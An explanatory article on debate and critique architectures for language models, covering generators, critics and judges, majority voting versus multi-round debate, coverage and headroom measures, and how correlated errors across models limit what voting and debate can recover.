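# Debate and critique architectures for language models: generating answers, criticising them and selecting what survives

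## The parts of a debate or critique system

In a debate or critique architecture, some calls to a language model propose answers to a question, others look for errors in those answers, and a last step decides which answer to keep. A language model samples each fragment of text from probabilities it learned in training, so it can answer the same question differently on different calls. Builders of these systems try to use that variation, because some answers may be right when others are wrong, and criticism may help to tell them apart. They also use these systems to help a person, or a weak model, assess the work of a stronger model.

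Papers use many names for the parts (proposer, debater, agent, verifier, aggregator), but the parts do only a few jobs. A *generator* is the model or model call that proposes a candidate answer. A *critic* is the model or model call that looks for errors in a candidate. A *judge*, which may be a model or a person, reads the candidates and the criticism and gives the verdict. The *selection rule* determines how the system arrives at one output. It may follow the judge, count votes, or apply a test, such as keeping the first answer in which no critic finds a fault. One model can do every job under different instructions.

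### One question from start to finish

Suppose a system receives this question: "A shop raises the price of a coat by 20 per cent, then takes 20 per cent off the new price. The coat now costs £96. What did it cost at the start?" The right answer is £100. This example is simple enough to follow by hand, though current models can solve it without help.

The system calls the generator three times, each time without the output of the other calls. The first answer is £96, based on the mistaken assumption that a rise of 20 per cent and a fall of 20 per cent cancel out. The second is £100, found by multiplying the two changes (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96) and dividing 96 by 0.96. The third is also £96, based on the same mistake as the first.

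A critic then checks each answer separately. It tests the first answer by using £96 as the starting price. The price rises to £115.20 and falls to £92.16 instead of £96, so the critic rejects the answer. For the second, £100 rises to £120 and falls to £96, so the critic accepts it. For the third, the critic wrongly accepts the claim that equal percentages cancel, and so accepts £96. Critics are language models too, and their output varies from call to call, as the generator's does.

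The judge now has the question, three answers and three critiques, two of which contradict each other about one number. It repeats the multiplication, gets £92.16, and returns £100 as its answer.

The prompts for such roles can be very short. Those for the debate system in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) are a few lines each. The debater must give the best possible answer and keep its reasoning private. The critic receives an opponent's answer and must look for flaws, missing constraints or alternative reasoning, then output only a corrected answer. The judge receives two candidates and is to pick the better one, or the closer one if both are wrong. The judge therefore sees none of the criticism, and in the coat example it would have had to find the failed multiplication unaided.

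### Two traditions called debate

In the coat example, nobody answers the critic. Systems called "debate" add a back-and-forth exchange, which two separate lines of research have used for different purposes.

*Peer debate* is meant to produce a better answer. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues had several copies of a model answer independently, then read one another's answers and revise, with the aim of reaching a common answer after a few rounds. In the coat example, a generator that first wrote £96 might read the multiplication in the second answer and change its answer. But the generator that wrote £100 also reads two matching answers that differ from its own, and it might switch to that answer.

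*Judged debate* is meant to help a judge, who may be weaker than the models that argue, reach a better verdict. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two models state answers, take turns making statements, and compete for a human judge's verdict. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game. For example, a judge might be able to multiply but not to work out the coat's original price. If one debater defends £96, and the other defends £100 and points out that £96 leads to £92.16, the judge only needs to check two multiplications.

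*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) makes the same distinction, between debate that a judge decides and round-robin discussion that ends in a vote. The two kinds have different criteria for success, so evidence that one works is weak evidence about the other. A peer debate succeeds if its final answer is right more often than the answer a builder could have got by other means. A judged debate succeeds if the argument helps the judge classify answers more accurately, even if the debaters already knew the right answer.

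### Baselines and measures

The simplest alternative to a debate or critique system is the *single-pass answer*, which comes from one model call with no criticism or vote. If the three samples for the coat are typical, the single-pass answer is right one time in three.

*Self-consistency*, the method of *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), samples one model several times independently and returns the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning that led to it. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition that several lines of reasoning often lead to the same correct answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different answers. This intuition fails in the coat example, where two samples make the same tempting mistake and the vote returns their wrong answer, £96.

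A right answer was nevertheless there to find, which is what *coverage* records. Coverage is the share of questions on which at least one candidate is correct. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate it for different numbers of samples from a single large batch. For a question with N samples, of which c are correct, the chance that a random draw of k samples contains a correct one is

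1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Averaging this over the questions gives the coverage at k samples. For the coat, N is 3 and c is 1, so the value is 1/3 for one sample, 2/3 for two and 1 for three. Coverage sets a ceiling on every selection rule that merely picks from the candidates. How near a system comes to the ceiling depends on what Brown and colleagues call precision, its ability to identify the correct samples among the rest. A critic that writes a corrected answer of its own, or a peer debate in which generators revise, can introduce an answer that was in none of the first samples, and so the ceiling does not bind it.

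Selection can go wrong by endorsing a wrong answer, called *false acceptance*, or by rejecting a right one. The critic judged two wrong answers and accepted one of them, the third candidate. One kind of error can do much more harm than the other. Elasky and colleagues argue that when the verdict serves as a reward in training, accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

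### Why checking may be easier than answering

A model's criticism of its own answers can help only if the model is better at checking answers than at producing them. The *generator-verifier gap* is the size of this difference. Researchers measure it in more than one way, and the methods give different numbers.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap as the accuracy gained by checking a generator's answers. A verifier g scores the answers from a generator f. Answers that score well then get more weight or, in the simplest version, answers that fail are discarded. The gap is the accuracy after this step minus J(f), the generator's average accuracy. In the coat example, the critic keeps one right answer and one wrong one, so accuracy rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and the gap is 1/6. With a faultless critic, the gap would have been 2/3. Because a generator that is already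 right 99 times in 100 can barely improve, Song and colleagues also divide each question's gain by the room left for improvement, which here gives 1/6 ÷ 2/3, or 1/4.

For a model that checks its own answers, *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) compares how often the model labels an answer correctly with how often it produces a correct one. If the generator gets one of three answers right and the critic labels two of them correctly, the gap is 1/3. However, a useless critic that rejected every answer would also label two of the three correctly. For candidates that a user supplies, the paper therefore subtracts the score that a model could earn by always giving the more common verdict.

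Checking an answer should often be easier than producing one, because a critic needs to find only one fault and can ignore everything else. One counterexample refutes a general claim, one input that produces the wrong output shows that a program is wrong, and one invalid step breaks a proof of any length. Irving and colleagues compare this to the contrast in complexity theory between problems that a computer can solve quickly (the class P) and problems whose solutions it can check quickly (the class NP). Song and colleagues give the example of Sudoku, where no known method of solving the puzzle stays fast as the grid grows, but checking a finished grid takes one pass over its rows, columns and boxes. Software can do the checking for some tasks, as proof checkers do for formal proofs and unit tests do for programs.

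A counterexample proves an answer wrong, but an answer can also be wrong when no one has found a counterexample. A program, for instance, can pass every test its author thought of and still be wrong. A check with simple rules can also be hard for a particular model. Song and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the skill to check sudoku because training data contains many worked examples of checking in mathematics but few in sudoku.

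For questions of fact, it is less clear whether checking an answer is easier than producing one. If the question is the year of an obscure treaty and the system has no source to consult, a critic cannot substitute the answer back or inspect the steps behind it. Song and colleagues reason that a model answers such a question correctly only if its training included the fact, and that checking then draws on the same memory and adds little. Davidson and colleagues qualify this by suggesting that a model may recognise that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it can name the capital, much as people can pick out a name from a list that they could not have recalled. In their account, a model that has seen a fact too rarely can neither produce nor check it, one that has seen it somewhat more often can check but not produce it, and one that has seen it often can do both. Only the middle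 case gives a critic an advantage over the generator, and a builder seldom knows which facts fall into it. Irving and colleagues give the extreme example of a coin that nobody ever reveals, where the judge learns nothing however long two debaters argue about heads or tails.

Davidson and colleagues also treat matters of taste separately. A reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it, and models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own, so there may well be a gap between judging good work and producing it. But with no agreed right answer, it is hard to tell when a critic has closed that gap.

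### The choices a builder makes

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveys 141 papers published from 2023 to 2025, which together describe 151 debate designs. The table condenses the survey's classification. Some designs appear under more than one option and some under none, so the shares in a row may not add up to 100 per cent.

| Choice | Options, with the share of designs |
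|---|---|
| Who generates | Copies of one model (81.5%); different models in the same debate (27.8%) |
| Which character the prompts give them | One shared by all (44.4%); distinct ones, such as experts in different fields (53.6%) |
| Who sees whose messages | Everyone sees everyone's (72.2%); messages follow a set pattern such as a chain or a star (23.2%); mostly within separate groups (3.3%) |
| What they see | The full text (86.1%); a summary (10.6%) |
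| In what order they speak | All at once in each round (47.0%); one after another (42.4%); a mixture (8.0%) |
| How many rounds | A fixed number, or until all agree, usually with a cap |
| Who decides | The participants together (52.3%); a judge (39.1%); usually the participants first, then a judge if they cannot agree (4.0%); other arrangements (4.6%) |
| By what rule (97 designs that specify one) | Majority vote (46.4%); unanimity (20.6%); assessment of the arguments (13.4%); scores (10.3%); weighted vote (5.2%); average of numerical answers (4.1%) |

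The survey counts only systems in which models discuss the same task with one another. It leaves out self-reflection and one-way feedback, so the coat system, with one critique per answer and no reply, would not qualify. The survey's classification still describes that system well enough: copies of one model generate answers without seeing each other's, each critique covers one candidate, there is a single round, and a judge who sees everything decides. The figure for full visibility is also weaker evidence of a preference than it looks, because any debate between just two models automatically counts as fully visible.

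Motger and colleagues conclude that researchers adopted the common pattern by convention and rarely compared it with the alternatives. A design involves about a dozen such decisions, and researchers often leave some of them unstated. When two papers report different results for "debate", the cause may lie in the exchange of arguments, or in a choice about visibility, order or voting that neither team set out to study.

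## When criticism can beat a majority vote

Peer debate could improve on a single answer through the vote, the exchange of answers, or both. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two effects by comparing a vote taken before any exchange with votes taken after two, three and five rounds of debate. Voting alone accounted for most of the improvement over a single answer, and adding rounds of debate often reduced that improvement. The paper also gives a mathematical reason to expect no improvement from exchange alone.

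### Exchange without judgement

In the model that Choi and colleagues propose, a generator holds a weight for every possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After a round of answers, the generator adds one to the matching weight for each answer it has read, including its own. This is Bayesian updating for a generator that treats every answer as evidence of equal strength.

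Suppose three identical generators each start with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. Each is right with probability 0.6, so on average each reads 1.8 right answers out of three. Its urn then holds 13 balls, of which 7.8 on average stand for the right answer, and 7.8/13 is again 0.6. In general, if a generator has total weight A, believes the right answer with probability p and reads N answers from generators that share its belief, its expected new belief is

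(A × p + N × p) / (A + N) = p.

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler may win or lose, but cannot expect to end up ahead by playing longer. Similarly, belief in the right answer rises to 9/13 if all three generators are right and falls to 6/13 if all three are wrong, and over many debates these changes cancel out.

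In this example, a single generator is right 60 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among the three first answers is right 64.8 per cent of the time. After the generators read one another's answers, each is still right 60 per cent of the time on average, but a new vote is right slightly less often, 64.6 per cent of the time, because all three have read the same answers and moved in the same direction.

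Choi and colleagues also prove that if the right answer is the most probable one, even with a probability well under one half, the chance that a vote selects it approaches certainty as independent voters are added. The guarantee applies only when the number of voters exceeds K/Δ², where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the right answer's lead in probability over the runner-up. With four options and a lead of 0.2, that means more than 100 voters. A second bound covers small groups whose members are right more than half the time, but it is loose. For five voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, it guarantees a success rate of only 9.5 per cent, while the true rate is 68 per cent. If a wrong answer is the most probable, as £96 seemed to be for the coat, adding voters makes the vote more likely to select it.

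The martingale result requires the generators that a model reads to have, on average, the same belief as that model. Identical generators that all read one another meet this condition. A chain of three or a ring of four may not, because its members read different answers and their beliefs diverge. If a debate mixes different models, individual beliefs can drift, but the pooled belief still behaves as a martingale if every model reads all the others and all start with the same total weight.

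A more consequential assumption is that generators count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so the model leaves out criticism in the ordinary sense. In the coat example, a generator that explains that £96 leads to £92.16 would add one ball to each urn, just as one that answers "£96" without explanation would.

### Seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, small open models from 2024. They used seven sets of questions, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense and a choice between two chatbot replies. With Llama, a single answer was right 62.0 per cent of the time on average, the best of nine debate set-ups reached 69.9 per cent, and a vote without debate reached 72.4 per cent. The corresponding figures for Qwen were 72.1, 73.8 and 76.9 per cent.

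The Qwen result depends on the arithmetic set, where the vote scored 99 per cent and the debate with the best average scored 76. Without those 100 questions, the two are nearly equal, at 73.2 per cent for the vote and 73.4 for the debate. With Llama, the vote still leads when arithmetic is excluded, at 69.7 per cent against 67.4. In a smaller test with three copies of GPT-4, one round of debate changed accuracy by a percentage point or less on each of four sets.

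Choi and colleagues also tracked the average accuracy of the individual generators from round to round and describe the curves as essentially flat. That is fair for medicine or sentence completion, but Qwen's accuracy in formal logic fell from 49.4 per cent in round 1 to 40.5 per cent in round 5. The curves also start at round 1, so they miss the effect of the first exchange. In arithmetic, that exchange appears to have lowered accuracy, since a single Qwen answer was right 81.4 per cent of the time but the round 1 average was 54.0 per cent. The data are better evidence that debate did not help these models on average than that it had no effect.

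The rule that software used to extract the final answer from each response determined whether debate or majority voting scored higher. On the school mathematics problems, majority voting with Qwen beat debate by 94.0 to 88.7 per cent when the prompt required a fixed answer format. Under the extraction rule from an earlier debate paper, debate won by 75.3 to 67.0 per cent. Part of the gain that earlier reports credited to debate may therefore have come from revised answers that were easier for the software to extract.

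Choi and colleagues then tried to bias the debate towards correct answers. When they froze each answer once it was correct, five rounds of debate among the Qwen copies reached 82.9 per cent accuracy, well above the majority vote. This method requires the answer key, so the result only shows how much a perfect critic might add. Two practical versions, which pulled generators towards the majority answer instead, reached about 76 per cent, which was better than ordinary debate but no better than the majority vote.

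### Counting gains and losses

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, start from the martingale and work out what a system must add to beat the vote. They sort questions into three groups by the answers given in the first round, before any exchange. In the first group, the vote was already right. In the second, the vote was wrong but at least one generator proposed the right answer. In the third, no generator proposed it. The share of questions in the second group is the *recoverable headroom*, H, which equals coverage minus the vote's accuracy.

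Three rates then describe the final decision. The *recovery rate* is how often the system ends up right on headroom questions, the *new-correct rate* is how often it ends up right when nobody first proposed the right answer, and the *damage rate* is how often it ends up wrong when the vote was right. The gain over the vote is

gain = H × recovery rate + P(no correct proposal) × new-correct rate − P(vote correct) × damage rate.

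The identity follows from the definitions, so it holds for any critic, including a debate, a judge or a coin toss.

In an invented set of 100 questions, the majority vote is right on 70, a minority of the proposed answers are right on 15, and no proposed answer is right on the other 15. If criticism recovers 40 per cent of the correct minorities (6 questions), finds a right answer in 5 per cent of the cases that had none (0.75), and spoils 4 per cent of the answers the vote got right (2.8), the net gain over the vote is 3.95 questions. If it spoils 10 per cent instead, it loses 7 right answers and ends 0.25 questions behind the vote.

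Damage has such a large effect because it applies to 70 questions, while recovery applies to 15. One extra percentage point of damage cancels almost five points of recovery, and in this example the whole gain disappears once the damage rate passes 9.6 per cent. Trying to improve a critic by making it more willing to overturn answers can therefore easily make the system worse.

Real systems have produced similar figures. Zhao and colleagues used mathematics questions to choose teams of four generators, then tested the teams on 300 exam questions from other subjects. The table shows their results beside the invented cases, all as percentages of the questions.

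| Case | Vote right | Headroom | Recovered | Newly correct | Damaged | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, 4% damage rate | 70.00 | 15.00 | 6.00 | 0.75 | 2.80 | +3.95 |
| Invented, 10% damage rate | 70.00 | 15.00 | 6.00 | 0.75 | 7.00 | −0.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, team chosen without labels | 72.33 | 11.67 | 5.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 | +4.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, team chosen with labels | 75.33 | 8.33 | 4.00 | 0.33 | 3.00 | +1.33 |
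| OLMo-3-7B, team chosen without labels | 55.33 | 14.67 | 5.33 | 0.67 | 3.00 | +3.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B, team chosen with labels | 54.00 | 15.33 | 4.00 | 0.33 | 2.00 | +2.33 |

Almost all the gain came from answers that some generator had already proposed. The debates produced a correct answer that no generator had proposed at the start on only one or two questions out of 300 (the new-correct column).

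Headroom is the most a system could recover, and the actual gain can be far smaller. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examined debates among three models on six benchmarks. The models split two to one in 39.1 per cent of cases, and the lone dissenter was right in about a quarter of those, which gives ten points of headroom. A classifier trained on the debate records overturned 48 votes, 39 of them correctly, for a net gain of 1.71 points. A language model acting as judge lost 1.37 points on the same task. Always siding with the dissenter would have been far worse, because the majority was right much more often.

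The damage from debate depends on whether generators abandon right answers together. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) gives a toy calculation for three models, in which each independently abandons the right answer with probability α and the chance of a wrong majority is at most 3α² − 2α³. This limit is about 4 per cent when α is 12 per cent, and about 10 per cent when α is 20 per cent. According to the paper, real models do not err independently here, because one plausible wrong argument can sway several of them at once. Collapses to a wrong majority can also come late. In the paper's debates, 18.6 per cent of them first appeared in the second round and 22.5 per cent in the third.

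### When a correct minority overtakes the majority

To describe how a system might recover a right answer, Zhao and colleagues extend the urn model. The score of each answer is the sum of the model's prior leaning towards it, the number of generators that proposed it, and a further term W for the evidence that checking has produced in its favour. All three are in units of votes. The correct minority wins if

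W(correct) − W(wrong) > score(wrong) − score(correct),

where the scores on the right count only prior leaning and votes.

For the coat, £96 has two votes and £100 has one. If the model has no prior bias towards either answer, the failed multiplication must count as more than one extra vote for £100. But £96 is an easy mistake to make, and a model that made it in two of three attempts is probably biased towards it. If that bias is equivalent to another vote for £96, the failed multiplication must count as more than two.

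Checking can also raise the right answer's share of the total support without raising it enough to win. The share rises whenever the right answer's share of the new support is larger than its existing share. Suppose the right answer, £100, starts with one vote and £96 has two, and a hesitant critic adds one unit of support to each. The share for £100 rises from 1/3 to 2/5, which counts as a gain by the martingale standard, but £96 still wins.

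Nobody can observe W inside a language model, so Zhao and colleagues estimated its effect. They took 50 debates for each of two models and two sets of questions, kept the candidate answers fixed, and changed only what one generator read from its peers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a real response from a correct peer shifted the odds about as much as two short messages of support among generators that had started out wrong. On the other set, it shifted the odds more than three such messages did.

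That could still reflect deference to whatever a peer concludes. A sharper test used correct and incorrect explanations of matched length, with the stated answers removed. Correct explanations moved the models further towards the right answer than incorrect ones did, for both models on both sets, so the reasons had an effect that counting answers cannot explain. In the same paper, three messages supporting the right answer raised accuracy from 32.5 to 65.5 per cent, but this is weaker evidence of judgement because the experimenters had chosen to support the right answer.

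### Results at a matched budget

Zhao and colleagues compared self-consistency with 20 samples against four-generator debates scored by a majority vote after the third round. Both methods used roughly the same number of calls. They tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, on questions from two mathematics sets, GPQA, and five exam subjects.

One experiment tested whether a better choice of generators creates more headroom. Small random changes to a model's weights produced hundreds of copies, from which teams of four were picked. The obvious rule is to pick the four copies with the highest scores on practice questions. The *coverage-based* rule is to add one copy at a time, choosing the one that answers the most practice questions that the team still misses. On 300 held-out mathematics questions with Qwen, at least one of the four top scorers was correct on 278. A coverage-based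 team reached 283, although two of its members had ranked only 25th individually.

A second version of the rule needs no answer key. It scores each answer by the share of the whole pool that gave it, and searches for a team with a high-scoring answer to every question. A common wrong answer therefore improves a copy's chance of being chosen. The table gives the average accuracy across the eight sets, in per cent.

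| Method | Answer key used to choose the team | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, 20 samples | No | 71.58 | 58.24 |
| Plain debate | No | 74.79 | 60.12 |
| Debate, coverage estimated from agreement | No | 76.22 | 61.53 |
| Vote among altered copies | Yes | 75.49 | 60.72 |
| Debate among the four top scorers | Yes | 76.47 | 62.09 |
| Debate, coverage from correct answers | Yes | 77.03 | 62.64 |

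On Qwen3-4B, plain debate leads self-consistency by an average of 3.21 points across eight test sets, but 2.5 of those points come from one 60-question exam subject, labelled Moral. Self-consistency scored 30 per cent there and debate scored 50, a difference of twelve questions that affects the average so much because each set has equal weight. Across the other seven sets, debate's average lead is 0.81 points. Its 1.88-point lead on OLMo also depends on the weighting. Self-consistency did better on both mathematics sets, and if each of the 1,685 questions counts equally, debate leads by eight questions, or half a point.

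Zhao and colleagues later repeated the debates five times with different random seeds. Plain debate on Qwen3-4B averaged 67.67 per cent on the Moral questions, with a standard deviation of 1.49 between runs. The original score was 50 per cent, and sampling luck is unlikely to explain so large a gap. They did not repeat self-consistency, so its score of 30 per cent may be just as unrepresentative. The claim that debate beats self-consistency on this model therefore rests on a single comparison, which the repeated runs make harder to trust.

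The evidence that coverage-based teams beat plain debate is stronger. Across the five runs, they gained an average of 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the model and the rule, though two of the four confidence intervals only just exclude zero. The intervals measure variation between runs, not the uncertainty from having only 60 questions per subject. The matched budget excludes the compute used to find the team. Testing the 500 altered copies of Qwen took roughly 27 to 110 GPU-hours per dataset.

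Another experiment separates the effect of exchange from that of the final choice. Zhao and colleagues applied the same decision rule, a vote with a judge to break ties, to the answers saved at every round. Averaged over four Qwen teams and five benchmarks, accuracy was 76.45 per cent on the first answers and 78.52 after three rounds. Exchange therefore added about two points beyond what the vote and judge achieved on the first answers. It also left less room for better selection to improve accuracy. Unanimous answers rose from 66 to 92 per cent of cases, while coverage, the share of cases with at least one right answer, fell from 84.0 to 80.6 per cent, so some right answers were lost before the final choice. The experiment does not show what the same number of calls would have achieved as extra independent samples.

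More headroom tended to go with larger gains, with a correlation of 0.77 across 20 combinations of team and benchmark on Qwen. Part of this correlation is built in, because headroom and gain are both calculated by subtracting the same first-round vote. OLMo was a clear exception on one mathematics set, where all four teams had between 3.3 and 6.3 points of headroom but finished below their own first vote.

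### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two theories are compatible. If checking adds no evidence, every W is zero and the model in *When Debate Helps* reduces to the counting of answers that Choi and colleagues describe. Other papers remove the martingale property in similar ways. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives more weight to confident answers and shows that expected correctness rises if more confident answers are more likely to be correct. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each model's private criticism of what it has read and finds that expected correctness also rises if that criticism favours correct answers.

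*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the martingale result with a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the first vote, and calls the two "seemingly opposing". The proof requires, among other conditions, that some response already fit the correct answer strongly and that such a response make the next round more accurate. The martingale result assumes symmetric counting, which rules out that second effect. Both theorems hold under their own assumptions, so a builder has to find out which assumptions describe the models being used.

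The experiments are harder to reconcile because they differ in several ways at once. Choi and colleagues used older models and allowed 512 tokens per response, while Zhao and colleagues allowed 4,096 or 8,192, which leaves more room for reasoning that a peer could check. The model also seems to matter. Zhao and colleagues found that the same debate protocol gave no gain over the vote with Qwen2.5-3B but a steady gain with Qwen3-4B. Prompt wording seems to matter less, since telling models to verify the other answers and simply telling them to compare and revise led to overall scores within 0.1 points of each other.

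How models respond to a wrong majority may explain much of the difference. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a controlled study of logical reasoning, models that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97 per cent of the time. When the majority was wrong, models differed widely in how often they corrected themselves. These corrections were rare, but they contributed more to final accuracy than any other type of change.

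## Generating candidate answers independently

The debates in the previous section almost never reached a right answer that no generator had proposed at the start. The first answers therefore limit most of what criticism and selection can achieve, and it matters that each generator writes its answer before seeing any other. A generator that reads a peer's mistake first may copy it, and a vote then counts the mistake twice. A system can always show the generators each other's answers later, but once they have seen them, it cannot find out what they would have written alone.

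Agreement after a debate can be misleading. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found that three rounds of debate on estimation questions shrank the spread of answers within a team by 93 per cent but barely changed the error its members shared. A builder who kept only the final answers would see that they were nearly unanimous and have no record of the earlier disagreement.

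Models also tend to keep their first answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models answer 50 opinion questions separately and then argue about them. In 92 to 97 per cent of comparisons, a model ended with its initial choice. Such questions have no right answer, so the result does not measure accuracy.

### What shared errors do to a vote

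Suppose three answerers each get 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. If they are always wrong on the same questions, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single answerer. The majority can also do worse than a single answerer. If exactly two answerers are wrong whenever any of them is, their 90 errors on 100 questions fall on 45 questions, and the majority is right only 55 per cent of the time.

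Researchers often express the loss as an effective number of answers,

N(effective) = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of two answers. With ρ at 0.3, eight answers are worth 2.6 independent ones. The formula comes from averaging numerical estimates, so for votes it is only a rough guide. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a similar result for groups of models whose errors all correlate equally: adding members does not necessarily drive the group's error to zero.

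Making the calls separately does not make the errors independent. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 open models 529 estimation questions, putting each question to each model about 350 times. They split each answer's error into the model's average error on that question and the answer's deviation from that average. The deviations were uncorrelated, as expected for separate calls. But the average error, which every call to the model shares, accounted for a median of 91 per cent of the variance. Combining thirty answers therefore reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 per cent compared with a single answer. If the models had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent.

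Repeated sampling thus removes a model's inconsistency but leaves its consistent mistakes. The models in this experiment were fairly small and had their extended thinking modes switched off. They also had little to check, because the task was to guess an unknown quantity. Voting works better on a mathematics problem where wrong attempts scatter over many answers.

### How many samples to take

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each call, the chance that at least one of k independent calls is correct is

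1 − (1 − p)^k.

The chance of getting at least one correct answer from several independent calls depends on p, the probability that a single call is correct. Five calls give a 97 per cent chance when p is 0.5, but a hundred calls give only a 63 per cent chance when p is 0.01. Coverage, the average of these chances across questions, therefore rises quickly at first and then slowly, as the questions still uncovered are increasingly those that the model rarely gets right. More samples do not help with questions where p is zero.

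Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, entered the open model gpt-oss-120b in a contest of 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. According to the contest's hosts, the model's coverage was about 45.5 problems with 20 samples and 49 with 100. Nitarach's system took a vote among eight samples and solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs, and 42 in the best run. Having fewer samples to choose from explains part of the gap. But a right answer that appears once in a hundred samples adds as much to coverage as one that appears every time. It will hardly ever win a vote, so the system needs some way to recognise that it is right.

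Guessing inflates coverage too. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94 per cent of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested a pool of models on the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without the answer options. At least one model was right on each question when the options were given, but no model was right on ten of the questions when they were removed. Removing the options also makes a question harder (average accuracy fell from 66 to 51 per cent), so guessing may not explain the whole difference. Even so, coverage on multiple-choice questions is a poor estimate of coverage on open ones.

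Drawing more samples can also lower the score when total time is limited, because each attempt gets less time. The contest allowed five hours in total, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved an average of 31 problems with eight samples per problem but only 26 in a run with 32 samples per problem. The share of correct attempts fell from 61 to 52 per cent.

### Temperature and prompts

*Temperature* controls how often a model picks words other than the most probable next one. At zero it nearly always picks the most probable word, so repeated calls add little. At high values the answers vary more but also contain more unlikely steps. Between these extremes, the exact value seems to matter little. Nitarach's system solved 38 problems at a temperature of 0.5, 40 at 0.8, an average of 39.3 at 1.0 and 37 at 1.2, and its score varied about as much between runs with identical settings. When Fortuna and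 Bertalanič raised the temperature from 0.4 to 0.8 and 1.0, their teams' error changed by about 1 per cent at most.

Nitarach tried to increase variety by mixing the original prompt with three alternatives, which told the model to start from small cases, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem and recall the standard techniques. When five, three or two of the eight attempts kept the original prompt, the system solved 40, 40 and 38 problems respectively. Nitarach concludes that more variety means worse performance, but the system solved 34 to 42 problems across runs with the original prompt alone, so a single run of each mixture shows neither harm nor benefit.

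Nitarach's explanation is that the errors were already uncorrelated, so the new prompts had nothing to improve. The evidence for this is faulty, because the formula used to estimate the correlation gives −1/(N − 1) for any question on which some of the N attempts are right and some wrong, whatever the model. A simpler explanation is that any variety the three alternatives added may have come with more errors, since they solved 37, 39 and 36 problems when used alone.

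Fortuna and Bertalanič found lower error when each team member had its own instructions, but the improvement was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of variants they had tried. Improving the prompt for every member helped more, cutting the average error by 0.20 orders of magnitude in the models that ran both versions. That was a larger reduction than the typical model got from thirty samples. Personas call for the same caution, because telling a model that it is a tax lawyer does not teach it any tax law.

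### How often different models make the same mistake

Using different models is the more promising way to get different errors, because it can change what the generators know. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same errors on exam questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on the HuggingFace leaderboard, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

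Pairs of models from the same developer or with the same base architecture agreed more often, but models from different companies could also make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two models.

More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across developers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. The study sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. On two sets of questions, models in the more accurate bands overlapped more in their mistakes, even after accounting for the overlap their accuracies would produce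 by chance. Harder questions showed only slightly more overlap, so difficulty explains little of the trend. Errors in the answer keys could explain some of it, since two strong models that answer correctly where the key is wrong would count as sharing a mistake.

Newer results also show that different models' errors overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. All 67 models in Chen's pool, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems.

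Chen models such joint failures by assuming that no model can answer some questions correctly and that the models err independently on the rest. If all models fail on 5 per cent of questions and each misses a quarter of the others, coverage is 71 per cent with one model and 93.5 per cent with three. A fourth model adds only about one point, and coverage cannot exceed 95 per cent however many models are used.

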